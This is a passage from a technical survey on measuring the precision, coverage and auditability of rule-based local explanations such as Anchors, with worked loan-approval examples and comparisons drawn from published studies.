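The lower bound of 0.82 for 15 agreeing rows holds only if nobody used those rows to choose the box. Suppose a search compares 100 boxes, each with 15 training rows and a true precision of 0.90. All 15 rows in a given box agree with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so around 21 boxes will have an estimated precision of 1. The search picks one of these, and its estimate is too high by 0.10, even though each box's estimate was unbiased before the selection. With 150 rows in each box, practically none would have an estimated precision of 1.

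*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality for any decision chosen and scored on the same data. For rules, the best score in a sample is on average at least as high as the true score of the best rule. The bias is largest for rules that cover few examples, because their estimates vary most. Consistent with this, *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) notes that rule learners often select very specific rules with high confidence on small parts of the data over more general rules with slightly lower confidence.

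*RCProb* (2026) gives some evidence from rules that summarise ensembles of decision trees. The earlier method it builds on tries many combinations of conditions and keeps candidates partly for their high precision on training data. On held-out data, the biggest gaps were among rules that applied to only a few cases. *RCProb* gives selection as a plausible explanation, citing Jensen and Cohen (2000), who showed that the highest score in a sample overestimates the true score of the item selected. To correct for this, it pulls each rule's estimate towards a prior estimate, more strongly when fewer cases support the rule. Pulling more strongly than the default setting made the predicted probabilities worse without improving the rules.

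Another remedy is to score rules on data not used in the search. Ribeiro and colleagues train their models on one part of each dataset, find anchors for cases in a second part, and compute precision and coverage on a third. This removes the optimistic bias but leaves fewer rows for scoring each rule. If 20% of the 768 diabetes rows are held out, a box with a coverage of 0.02 contains about three of them. Even if all three match the rule's prediction, the 95% lower bound on precision is only 0.37. Held-out data of this size is enough to estimate an average over many rules, but too small to support a claim about the one rule a particular person receives.

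The problem is much easier to solve with sampled data, since getting new samples requires only model calls. Dandl and colleagues score boxes on both kinds of data. The training score is mainly a check that the search worked, since a method that looks for pure boxes in the training data should find ones with a precision of 1 there. The score on new samples is the better estimate of how the model behaves.

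### Calibrating a rule with Venn prediction

In *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022) give each rule's precision as a range instead of a single figure. They typically use 40% of the data to train the model, 20% to find rules, 20% to calibrate them and 20% to test them. If n calibration rows satisfy a rule and the model gives k of them the rule's label, the range runs from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1). The lower end is the precision that would result if one more case satisfied the rule and the model gave it a different label, and the upper end is the precision if the model gave it the rule's label.

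If 15 calibration rows satisfy a rule and all agree, Venn prediction gives a range of 0.94 to 1. This does not contradict the lower bound of 0.82, which is the lowest plausible value for this rule's true precision, because the range has a different guarantee. Venn prediction guarantees that one of the probabilities it produces is calibrated, meaning that among many cases given a probability of 0.9, about 90% turn out as predicted. It does not guarantee that 95% of the ranges contain the true precision.

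The range's width is 1/(n + 1), so a wide range means that few calibration rows satisfy the rule. A rule that no calibration row satisfies gets the range 0 to 1. Alkhatib and colleagues generated anchors for 12 datasets and found average widths from 0.002 on a breast cancer dataset to 0.38 on a bank-marketing dataset, where many rules had almost no calibration rows. When they weighted the bank-marketing rules by coverage, the average fell to 0.002. Most cases that satisfied any rule therefore satisfied a well-supported one, but someone who received one of the rarely satisfied rules would have very little reason to trust its stated precision.

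### What an outside auditor needs

Everything so far assumes that the person checking the rule can query the model. A group of refused applicants usually can't, and can only pool the decisions and explanations they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many such cases an auditor needs when the company may be giving misleading explanations.

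In their set-up, the auditor receives n random inputs, each with the model's answer and an explanation. An explanation consists of a region and a simple rule for predicting the model's answers inside it. For anchors, the region is a box and the rule predicts a single label. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the inputs in its region, which for an anchor means a precision of 1 − γ or less. The auditor wants to estimate the share of inputs with bad explanations.

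Checking one applicant's box requires other applicants who fall inside it. If a box covers 0.006% of applicants, an auditor would need about 17,000 applicants to expect one more person in it, and about a million to expect 59. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest coverage of any region. They construct models with different shares of bad explanations that look identical to anyone who sees only a few points in each region, so an auditor cannot avoid this requirement by combining weak evidence from many boxes.

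They also prove that an auditor can succeed with enough data. The method is to split the cases into two halves and check the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is at most on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share.

These theorems show how the number of cases an audit needs grows as regions shrink, but they leave the number itself very uncertain. With λ = 0.00006, γ = 0.05 and both tolerances at 0.01, the lower bound is about 300 cases using the constants in the proof, while the upper bound is around 67 billion before constants. The lower bound also concerns the worst case, in which someone has chosen the model and the explanations to defeat the auditor. It is more restrictive when λ is tiny. For explanations that fit a linear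 model inside a ball, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with d features in which each explanation for points on one surface is either wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the inputs, which is less than one in a billion with 20 features. They think anchors for tabular data with few features can be auditable, but not anchors for images.

Because λ is the smallest coverage of any region, a single tiny box can make an audit look infeasible even if nearly everyone has a large one. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that depends less on one extreme case. The paper studies how to estimate the average label in the region around each point, which amounts to estimating precision when the region is a box with a single predicted label. Its measure is based on the largest set of points in which no point lies in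 another's region. Suppose the bank gives box A to refused applicants with x₁ up to 6, box B to other refused applicants, and a box over the approval corner to everyone it approves. The largest such set then has three points, for example (2, 9), (8, 2) and (8, 9), because any two applicants who receive the same box lie in each other's region. If every applicant instead received a tiny box of their own, the set could include all of them.

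Bressan and colleagues reduce this to two numbers. The first is the size of the largest such set for which the possible models could produce every combination of answers. The second is the size of the largest such set in which every point's region contains an input with a different answer. An auditor can learn the averages for every distribution of applicants if and only if both numbers are finite, and the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to their sum. The second number is 0 if no box contains an exception, but an auditor who doubts the explanations can't assume that.

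Their method takes the share of sampled cases in a region that have the label. If no other sampled case is in the region or has a region that includes the point, it predicts the label from what is known about the possible models. For a region that contains a share λ of the population, the expected squared error after m cases is at most 7/(2mλ). With 10,000 cases and a coverage of 0.02, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.13. This supports the earlier warning about small regions, since many small boxes that do not overlap require many samples. Dasgupta and colleagues prove a related result for explanations in general, that nobody can verify them from samples unless many inputs share an explanation.

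Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can choose the inputs can sample directly inside a box and apply the test from Havasi and colleagues. In that test, 459 agreeing answers establish a precision of at least 0.99 with 99% confidence, however small the box is. This precision is for inputs sampled uniformly from the box. To check the precision for real applicants, the auditor would also need to know which inputs in the box are likely to occur, and for a very small box there may be almost no data on that.

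## Checking estimated precision against exact computation

If a model can be written as a logical formula over a finite set of inputs, we can compute a rule's precision without sampling. We count the inputs that satisfy the rule, then count how many of those get the predicted answer.

Suppose a lender's model reads four yes-or-no features and approves applicants who have both a guarantor and a job, or both a home and savings:

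approve = (guarantor ∧ job) ∨ (home ∧ savings)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". An approved applicant who has all four features gets the rule "has a guarantor" as an explanation. Eight combinations of features include a guarantor. The model approves the four that also include a job, and the one that has a home and savings but no job. The rule's precision is therefore 5/8, or 0.625.

This figure treats every combination as a possible applicant. If the lender's form let only people with jobs name a guarantor, four of the eight combinations could never occur. The model approves all of the other four, so the precision would be 1. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore encode the set of valid inputs as well as the model and the rule. If # stands for the number of inputs that meet a condition,

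precision = #(rule ∧ valid ∧ predicted answer) / #(rule ∧ valid)

### Counting in trees and networks

Counting is easy for a decision tree because each input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) count the inputs on each path by multiplying the numbers of values the path allows for each feature. In their example, a rule fixes one of three features, and the other two can take four values each. Of the 16 inputs that satisfy the rule, 15 follow paths to the predicted class (3, 3 and 9 on three separate paths) and one follows a path to a different class, so the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94.

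With continuous features, precision is computed from areas instead of counts. The model in the running example is a small tree that refuses if x₁ is at most 6, refuses if x₁ is above 6 and x₂ is at most 4, and otherwise approves. Inside box C, which has an area of 80, the two refusal paths cover areas of 60 and 8, so the precision is again 68/80 = 0.85.

Exact computation is much harder for neural networks. Narodytska and colleagues used binarized networks, in which all weights and activations are −1 or 1. Each neuron adds up values of −1 or 1 and compares the sum with a threshold, which amounts to checking whether at least k statements in a list are true. A logical formula can express that check exactly. Their networks had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formulas had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses.

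Exact counting was infeasible even at this size, so the evaluation used ApproxMC3, which approximates the counts. At the settings used, it guarantees only that a count has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The evaluation relied on earlier studies in which the actual error was about 4%. If both counts were off by 4% in opposite directions, the precision would be off by about 8%, so approximation error alone could explain a small discrepancy for a single anchor.

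### The gap between reported and counted precision

Narodytska and colleagues trained one network on each of three datasets used by Ribeiro and colleagues, then generated anchors for 300 random test inputs per dataset with a precision threshold of 0.95. The precision estimated by Anchors averaged over 0.99, but the precision found by counting was much lower.

| Dataset | Model accuracy | Average gap, all combinations | Average gap, near the query point |
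|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Loans (lending) | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The third column implies average precisions of roughly 0.65, 0.74 and 0.86. The last column is based only on inputs that satisfy the anchor and differ from the query point in at most half of the remaining features.

Sampling error and the upward bias from selecting the best-looking rule could explain a gap of a few hundredths, but hardly one of 0.34. If a rule's precision were 0.65 under the distribution that Anchors samples from, 20 samples in a row would agree with the rule's prediction only about once in 5,500 attempts.

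Most of the gap probably comes from the reference distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues build their samples from real rows, so common combinations appear often and many others never appear, while the count gives every combination the same weight. In the running example, this difference alone can produce a gap of 0.24, since "always refuse" can have a precision of 1 for real applicants and 0.76 for uniform inputs.

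Counting does not itself lower the figures. Narodytska and colleagues point out that when every combination is valid, ordinary random sampling can measure the same precision very efficiently. Counting is more useful when constraints make valid inputs hard to find by random sampling. The results near the query point also support the distribution as an explanation, because the gap on the income data shrank by 0.14 although the anchors and their reported precisions were the same. The remaining gaps don't show how the anchors would perform on real people, since changing up to half of someone's other features can easily produce an unrealistic person.

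### Searching under a uniform distribution

If the mismatch between distributions were the only problem, Anchors should do well when it searches with uniform samples. Izza and colleagues tested this on decision trees. They ran Anchors on up to 500 inputs per dataset, once with the training data and once with uniformly sampled data, and computed the precision of the anchors from both runs under a uniform distribution. The threshold was again 0.95.

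| Dataset | Precision, search on training data | Precision, search on uniform data | Average features per anchor (training, uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.8% | 93.7% | 7.0, 10.0 |
| Dermatology | 32.9% | 87.2% | 4.8, 13.1 |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 69.4% | 97.3% | 7.9, 3.6 |
| Letter | 71.3% | 66.3% | 13.2, 13.7 |
| Soybean | 33.6% | 75.0% | 8.6, 19.2 |
| Spambase | 63.3% | 65.3% | 6.3, 28.0 |
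| Texture | 32.2% | 31.6% | 16.5, 17.5 |

Uniform sampling helped a lot on four datasets and made little difference on the other three. Only the chess anchors had an average precision above the threshold. The reference distribution therefore matters greatly but cannot explain the whole shortfall.

Shorter and more precise rules existed. With the same threshold, a solver that read the trees directly found rules with average precisions of 96.1% to 99.8%, using an average of 3.7 to 8.0 features. On the spam data, its rules used 3.7 features, while the anchors from uniform sampling used 28, about 86% of which were not on the path that the input follows through the tree. The solver had a large advantage because Anchors can only query the model.

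### Looking for a single counterexample

A simpler check is whether a rule has any exceptions. A logic solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. For the lender's rule "has a guarantor", the solver might return an applicant with a guarantor but no job, home or savings. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule's precision is exactly 1 over the whole input space.

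Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this check to anchors for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They trained models with 50 trees per class on five datasets and explained every distinct row. They called an anchor "incorrect" if it had any counterexample, "redundant" if it had none but included an unnecessary condition, and "correct" otherwise.

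| Dataset | Correct | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (lending) | 97.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Income (adult) | 17.9% | 1.6% | 80.5% |
| Reoffending (compas) | 13.9% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| German credit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

These figures look worse than the counted precisions because the check marks an anchor as incorrect if it has any counterexamples, whether its precision is 0.999 or 0.5. The target precision in Anchors is only 0.95, so many of these failures are unsurprising.

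Removing the counterexamples requires longer rules. For German credit, anchors had 2.2 conditions on average, and the versions that Ignatiev and colleagues repaired or trimmed had 9.0. For lending, the average rose only from 1.3 to 1.4. The check took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average.

### Do impossible counterexamples matter?

Ribeiro and colleagues state that, when an anchor holds, changes to the other feature values do not matter. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) argues that, if this is true, an anchor should guarantee the prediction for every input that satisfies it, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. He concludes that people should not use such methods where trust matters, especially where failures could be catastrophic.

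Ribeiro and colleagues also say that the prediction is "almost" always the same, and their formal definition allows exceptions. One counterexample refutes a rule presented as a guarantee, but not a claim of 95% precision.

The other objection to the strict view is that a counterexample may be an input that cannot occur. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a pregnant man, and they exclude such inputs before looking for explanations. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) measured how much difference impossible inputs make for boosted trees. On most datasets, fewer than 20% of anchors were correct when the check counted every combination of feature values. When it used background knowledge to exclude impossible combinations, the share was mostly above 60%. Marques-Silva accepts that some inputs may be impossible, but he thinks the remaining errors are too common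 for anchors to be trusted.

Some counterexamples are real data points. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a small model to classify animals and used Anchors to explain why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile. The anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset fits that description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An exact explanation had six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

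It seems right to ignore counterexamples only when there is good evidence that they cannot occur. For example, a lender's form can make some combinations of feature values impossible. If a combination is merely absent from past data, the next applicant may still have it.

Excluding inputs can also produce rules about features the model never uses, such as "is pregnant" for a model that depends only on whether the patient is a woman. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage-based explanations remove such rules.

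### Explanations that are exact over a sample

A compromise is to require that a rule has no counterexample in a given dataset, and that dropping any condition would create one. Cooper and Amgoud show that such explanations need only the model's answers on the dataset, so they work for black boxes. The lender's formula comes from one of their examples, where the sample corresponds to these six applicants:

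| Guarantor | Job | Home | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | yes | approve |

For the applicant in the fifth row, the rules "has a guarantor" and "has a home and savings" both have a precision of 1 over this sample. The model approves both sampled applicants with a guarantor. Over all combinations, the first rule's precision falls to 0.625, while the second's stays at 1. The sample contains nobody with a guarantor and no job. If the form rules out that combination, the first rule is right for everyone who can apply. If the combination is missing by chance, the rule is wrong for three of the eight possible applicants with a guarantor.

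Checking a rule against the rows of a dataset is much faster than checking it over the full input space. With m rows and n features, checking a rule takes a number of steps proportional to m × n, and finding one takes at most about m × n². For 10,000 rows and 50 yes-or-no features, that is around 500,000 steps to check a rule and 25 million to find one. The full input space has about 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking a rule over all of it is co-NP-complete even when the model is known.

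A rule can be exact but cover very few rows. Only two applicants in the table have a guarantor, so they provide almost no evidence about the next applicant who has one. Rules for different cases can also conflict, as the earlier rules about low savings and high income did.

### CovAXp

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents CovAXp, a method for finding short rules that are exact over a sample. For each row whose answer differs from the query point's, CovAXp lists the features that differ. In the lender's sample, the first refused applicant differs from the fifth row in guarantor, home and savings, the second in guarantor and home, and the third in guarantor and savings. A rule excludes all three applicants if it includes at least one differing feature for each, so it can use either guarantor alone or home and savings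 together.

Finding the shortest such rule is NP-hard, so CovAXp uses a heuristic. It first tries the features that exclude the most remaining rows, giving a smaller bonus to features whose value the query point shares with same-answer rows. It skips any feature that would make an earlier choice redundant, and it backtracks if it gets stuck. The resulting rule has no unnecessary conditions but may not be the shortest.

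They compared it with Anchors and three other sample-based methods on random forests for 35 datasets, explaining ten inputs from each. MinAXp finds the shortest exact rule, FastAXp finds an exact rule quickly without trying to minimise its length, and GreedyCF builds one greedily and may keep unnecessary conditions. The results cover 322 of the 350 inputs, because Anchors or GreedyCF ran out of time or memory on the rest.

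| Method | Average conditions | Average time (seconds) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62.0 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| GreedyCF | 4.54 | 19.6 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| MinAXp | 2.36 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

CovAXp's rules were nearly as short as possible, and it never took much more than a second. Its precision is 1 by construction, because Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues scored the rules on the same rows that the search used. The table therefore does not show how often the rules fail on new inputs. The rules' recall was only half that of the anchors.

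The anchors' precision of 0.97, measured on real training rows, is far above the counted averages of 0.65 to 0.86 for the binarized networks. The comparison is rough because the models and most of the datasets differ, and Anchors also draws on the training data for its samples. Still, it fits the view that anchors are much more reliable on inputs that occur in practice than on arbitrary combinations of feature values.

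Users can also let CovAXp admit some rows with different answers in exchange for a shorter rule. When CovAXp had to exclude only 96% of those rows, the average for Anchors, its rules were shorter than anchors on 30 of 34 datasets.

### Which models exact methods can handle

Exact explanations are easiest to compute for linear classifiers and naive Bayes, which adds up separate evidence from each feature. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) calculate, for each feature, how far the model's score could fall if that feature took its worst value. They then fix features one by one, starting with the largest possible fall, until the remaining features together cannot change the prediction. This gives the shortest possible explanation in tens of microseconds, while Anchors took 1.55 seconds on average.

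Marques-Silva's 2023 overview also lists efficient methods for decision trees, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and monotonic models, whose output never falls when an input rises. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) adds a method for linear classifiers that can decline to answer. Neural networks and Bayesian networks were still hard to handle at scale in 2023. In 2026, Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues still named complex models as an obstacle, along with kernel support vector machines and models whose owners will not disclose them. Images are also difficult because no simple formula defines which grids of pixels are valid pictures.

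Most of these methods find rules with no counterexamples. Computing a precision below 1 is usually harder, because it requires counting all the counterexamples rather than checking whether one exists. Izza and colleagues can compute it exactly for decision trees, but Narodytska and colleagues had to approximate the counts even for small binarized networks.

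## Trade-offs between coverage, precision and maximality

Accepting lower precision usually allows a larger region. In the running example with a uniform distribution, box A is the largest pure box around (2, 2). If the rule is allowed to be wrong for some of the inputs it covers, the box can extend past x₁ = 6 into the approval corner.

| Required precision | Best box (x₂ free) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
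| 1.00 | x₁ from 0 to 6 (box A) | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | x₁ from 0 to 6.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | x₁ from 0 to 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | x₁ from 0 to 8 (box C) | 0.80 |
| 0.76 | the whole square | 1.00 |

The model approves 60% of the strip between x₁ = 6 and the box's upper limit u, so the box's precision is 1 − 0.6(u − 6)/u. Setting this equal to the required precision τ and solving for u gives a best coverage of 0.36/(τ − 0.4). Boxes that grow upwards from box B cover less at every precision above 0.76.

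The curve cannot rise as the required precision increases. Every box with a precision of at least 0.95 also has a precision of at least 0.85, so a stricter requirement can only remove candidates.

This is true of the best box, but shrinking a particular box can lower both measures. Removing the part of box C with x₁ below 2 lowers its coverage from 0.80 to 0.60. Its precision also falls, from 0.85 to 0.80, because all the removed inputs were refusals. *MAnchors* describes coverage falling and precision rising as Anchors adds conditions, but only the fall in coverage is certain. For a refused applicant at (8, 2), adding "x₁ above 6" to an empty rule lowers its precision from 0.76 to 0.40. Anchors usually avoids such conditions because it keeps the most precise candidates.

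The curve also depends on the reference distribution. If 70% of applicants have x₂ below 4, the best coverage is 0.70 at a precision of 1, 0.80 at a precision of 0.95, and 1.00 at a precision of 0.88.

### Maximality below a precision of 1

Maximality needs a new definition if the box may contain errors. A natural one is to call a box maximal at threshold τ if its precision is at least τ and any extension along a single feature would lower its precision below τ. Box A is then maximal at 1 but not at 0.95, and box C is maximal at 0.85.

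Lower precision thresholds allow many more maximal boxes. At a precision of 1, only boxes A and B are maximal around (2, 2). At 0.85 there are infinitely many, because a box can extend slightly past both x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4 in different proportions. Their coverages range from 0.64 to 0.80, so maximality is a poor guide to how close a box is to the best.

Testing one feature at a time is also not enough to establish maximality when the precision threshold is below 1. Every part of a pure box is pure, but a box with a precision of 0.90 can contain parts with much lower precision. Suppose a model refuses the 10% of applicants who have neither a guarantor nor a job and the 80% who have both. It approves the 5% with only a guarantor and the 5% with only a job. The rule "no guarantor and no job" has a precision of 1 for refusals. Dropping either condition lowers the precision to 0.67, so the rule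 passes the one-feature test at a threshold of 0.80. Dropping both conditions gives a precision of 0.90, so the region containing all applicants also meets the threshold.

A maximal box with errors may limit a feature that the model ignores. For example, if older applicants more often have two high scores, widening the age limit can push the precision below the threshold even though the model ignores age. A maximal pure box could limit such a feature only if parts of the input space had zero probability.

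Some methods avoid maximality on purpose. CFIRE, for example, starts from the smallest box that contains a group of examples. Its developers, Müller and colleagues, question whether a rule learned from data should imply, as some anchors do, that the model's behaviour stays the same to infinity. Small boxes are safer where data are scarce, but they have lower coverage, and their limits may reflect only where the examples happened to lie.

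### Maximising coverage above a precision floor

Anchors maximises coverage above a precision floor, so the user can set an acceptable error rate without deciding how to weigh coverage against precision. One drawback is that the objective accepts errors within that limit for any gain in coverage, however small. At τ = 0.95, the best box in the running example includes approved applicants but has only 0.05 more coverage than box A. The floor also excludes a rule with a precision of 0.949, however much it covers.

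MAIRE has the same goal but searches by gradient ascent, which adjusts the ends of the intervals in small steps that improve a score. Exact coverage is unsuitable for this because moving a side slightly usually changes no point's membership, so the gradient is zero. Sharma and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test "is z positive?" with

Γ(z) = 0.4σ(15z) + 0.6 × 1(z > 0)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Γ(0) is set to 0.5. All features run from 0 to 1. With D features, a point must meet 2D conditions, one for each end of each interval. MAIRE applies Γ to the margin by which the point meets or misses each condition, averages the results, subtracts 0.8 and applies Γ again. The result, h(x), should be near 1 inside the box and near 0 outside.

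Smoothed coverage is the average of h over the data. Smoothed precision is the share of the total h that belongs to points with the query point's label. MAIRE then maximises

smoothed coverage + λ₁ × smoothed precision × (1 + sgn(P − precision)) − λ₂ × (distance by which the box misses the query point)

Here P is the precision floor, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The sgn term uses the exact precision on the data. Below the floor, the bracket equals 2 and the search optimizes both precision and coverage. Above the floor, it equals 0 and the search optimizes only coverage.

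Smoothing makes points outside the box count a little. For box A, the approved applicant at (8, 9) has an h of about 0.12. Over the whole square, smoothing raises box A's coverage from 0.60 to about 0.65 and lowers its precision from 1 to about 0.94.

The distortion can be far worse with more features. With 14 features, there are 28 conditions, and a point that fails one but easily meets the other 27 averages about 0.96. This is well above the cut-off of 0.8, so its h is about 0.97 even though it lies outside the box. Sharma and colleagues prove error bounds that require the first constant in Γ to be below 1/(2D) and the cut-off to be above 1 − 1/(4D). The values they use, 0.4 and 0.8, meet these requirements only for a single feature.

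Sharma and colleagues' own measurements show that smoothed precision can differ greatly from true precision. The mean squared difference was 0.13 on the abalone data, 0.10 on German credit and 0.32 on the adult income data, where it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.57. The errors in coverage were small, with a mean square of at most 0.0015. Sharma and colleagues call the differences insignificant and say they shrink as features are added, but the adult data has more features than abalone and larger errors in both precision and coverage.

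Because the sgn term uses the exact precision, a poor approximation can misdirect the search but cannot make a box below the precision floor appear to meet it. Gradient ascent can still stop at a local maximum. In one of the MAIRE paper's synthetic tests, the best box could span either the full width or the full height of the square, much like boxes B and A. MAIRE found the larger one, but the paper notes that it could equally have found the other.

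### Combining the measures into one score

A single score makes rules easy to rank, but it hides a decision about how much weight to give coverage. Müller and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, alongside precision. The table compares F1 with two simple averages. "Error removed" is the share of the base-rate error that a rule eliminates.

| Region | F1 | Average of coverage and precision | Average of coverage and error removed |
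|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Box B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Box C | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Whole square | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

F1 is nearly the same for box A as for the empty rule, which has no conditions and so covers everyone. In the population where 70% have low savings, the empty rule even scores higher than box B, 0.94 against 0.89. Covering more of the refusals raises F1, and when refusals are common, the easiest way to cover them all is to include everyone.

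The averages give different winners because they put precision on different scales. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses a weighted average of this sort to choose a few local explanations that together describe a model. It combines the set's coverage with its reduction in loss relative to a baseline, which resembles the error removed. The weights were equal, and the results were not very sensitive to them. The score is practical to optimize because adding explanations one at a time, always choosing the one that raises it most, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of that size.

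A weighted average can miss some good compromises whatever the weights. With plain precision in the running example, the best choice is box A if the weight on coverage is below 0.375 and the whole square if it is above that. Box C is never the best choice, because the trade-off curve bends inwards between box A and the whole square. Setting a precision floor of 0.85 does select box C.

Another option is to return several rules and let the user choose. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) seeks sets of explanations in which none is better than another on correctness or explainability without being worse on the other measure. Its local version only requires that no explanation within a chosen distance on each measure is better in this way.

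The full test, applied to coverage and precision, keeps boxes A and C and the whole square. It drops box B because box A is just as precise and covers more, even though both boxes are maximal. Losing box B would hurt an applicant who can change her income but not her savings, which is a reason not to choose rules by these two measures alone. Reporting the whole curve is the most informative way to compare methods, but a person who has just been refused a loan probably wants one or two rules.

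### Comparing methods at the same precision

Comparing two methods' coverage is misleading if one method's rules are less precise. Suppose one method limits only x₁ and the other limits only x₂, and each finds the largest box that meets its minimum precision.

| Required precision | Coverage, limiting x₁ | Coverage, limiting x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The method that limits x₁ has higher coverage than the other method at either precision. But if someone runs it at a precision of 0.95 and the other at 0.80, the coverages are 0.65 and 0.80, so the worse method seems better.

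Published comparisons sometimes compare the coverage of rules that differ in precision. Takemura and Inoue (2024) compared their rules with anchors for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*. Their rules had higher coverage on every dataset they could run. But their method has no precision floor, and its precision was between 0.8 and 0.9 on most datasets, while all the anchors exceeded 0.95. The higher coverage may come from a better search or simply from accepting more errors.

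Even on one model, the choice of score can reverse the ranking of methods. In an example from Müller and colleagues on blood donors, CFIRE had higher precision than Anchors (0.933 versus 0.893) but a lower F1 (0.835 versus 0.893).

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the coverage of anchors and LIME at equal precision. Their simulated user applied a LIME explanation to a new case only if it gave a probability above a threshold. For each dataset and model, they set that threshold so that LIME's average precision equalled that of the anchors.

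| Data | Logistic regression (anchors, LIME) | Boosted trees (anchors, LIME) | Neural network (anchors, LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.7%, 21.6% | 9.7%, 20.2% | 7.6%, 17.3% |
| Reoffending | 6.8%, 17.3% | 4.8%, 2.6% | 1.1%, 1.5% |
| Loans | 28.6%, 12.2% | 28.4%, 9.1% | 16.6%, 5.4% |

LIME had higher coverage than anchors in five of the nine comparisons and lower coverage in four. The test favoured LIME because Ribeiro and colleagues tuned LIME's thresholds on the test data. Those thresholds ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user would not know which to apply. Anchors did better when the simulated user saw several explanations that a greedy procedure had chosen for their joint coverage.

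### Cases without a rule

Raising the required confidence lowered coverage for Anchors but raised it for ReasonX. Both methods explained the same type of boosted-tree model on 100 test cases from the adult income data. The ReasonX figures below come from a surrogate tree of depth 3.

| Required confidence | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | ReasonX: precision | ReasonX: coverage | Cases with a ReasonX rule |
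|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.964 | 0.607 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 0.893 | 0.225 | 0.974 | 0.645 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 70% |

Anchors always returns a rule and makes it narrower when the requirement is stricter. ReasonX takes the rule from the tree leaf that contains the case. It returns nothing if the leaf's confidence is too low or if the tree's prediction for the case differs from the black box's. A stricter requirement therefore removes some of ReasonX's rules from the average and leaves the rest unchanged.

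If cases without a rule count as zero coverage, ReasonX's averages become 0.492, 0.490 and 0.486, so the increase disappears. These figures imply that the rules lost between 0.80 and 0.90 covered about 3% of inputs on average, and those lost between 0.90 and 0.95 covered about 7%. The rules that remained mostly came from large leaves.

After this correction, ReasonX still covers about twice as much as Anchors. Part of the gap may be due to how each tool measures coverage, since the Anchors scores come from its own package and the ReasonX scores come from statistics stored in its tree. A fair comparison would score both sets of rules on the same inputs and report the share of cases with no rule.

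*An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta, 2024) describes a similar pattern for sets of rules, in which a higher precision threshold leaves fewer rules and more uncovered cases. A recursive version runs the method again on those cases, which recovers coverage but makes the list of rules longer.

### The same trade-off in people

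People who use explanations to predict a model's answers face the same choice between answering more cases and making fewer mistakes. The 26-person study by Ribeiro and colleagues measured both. Participants first saw ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's output on ten random test cases. They tried ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Each person used LIME for one of two datasets, income or reoffending, and anchors for the other. They also predicted a system's answers to 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing explanations.

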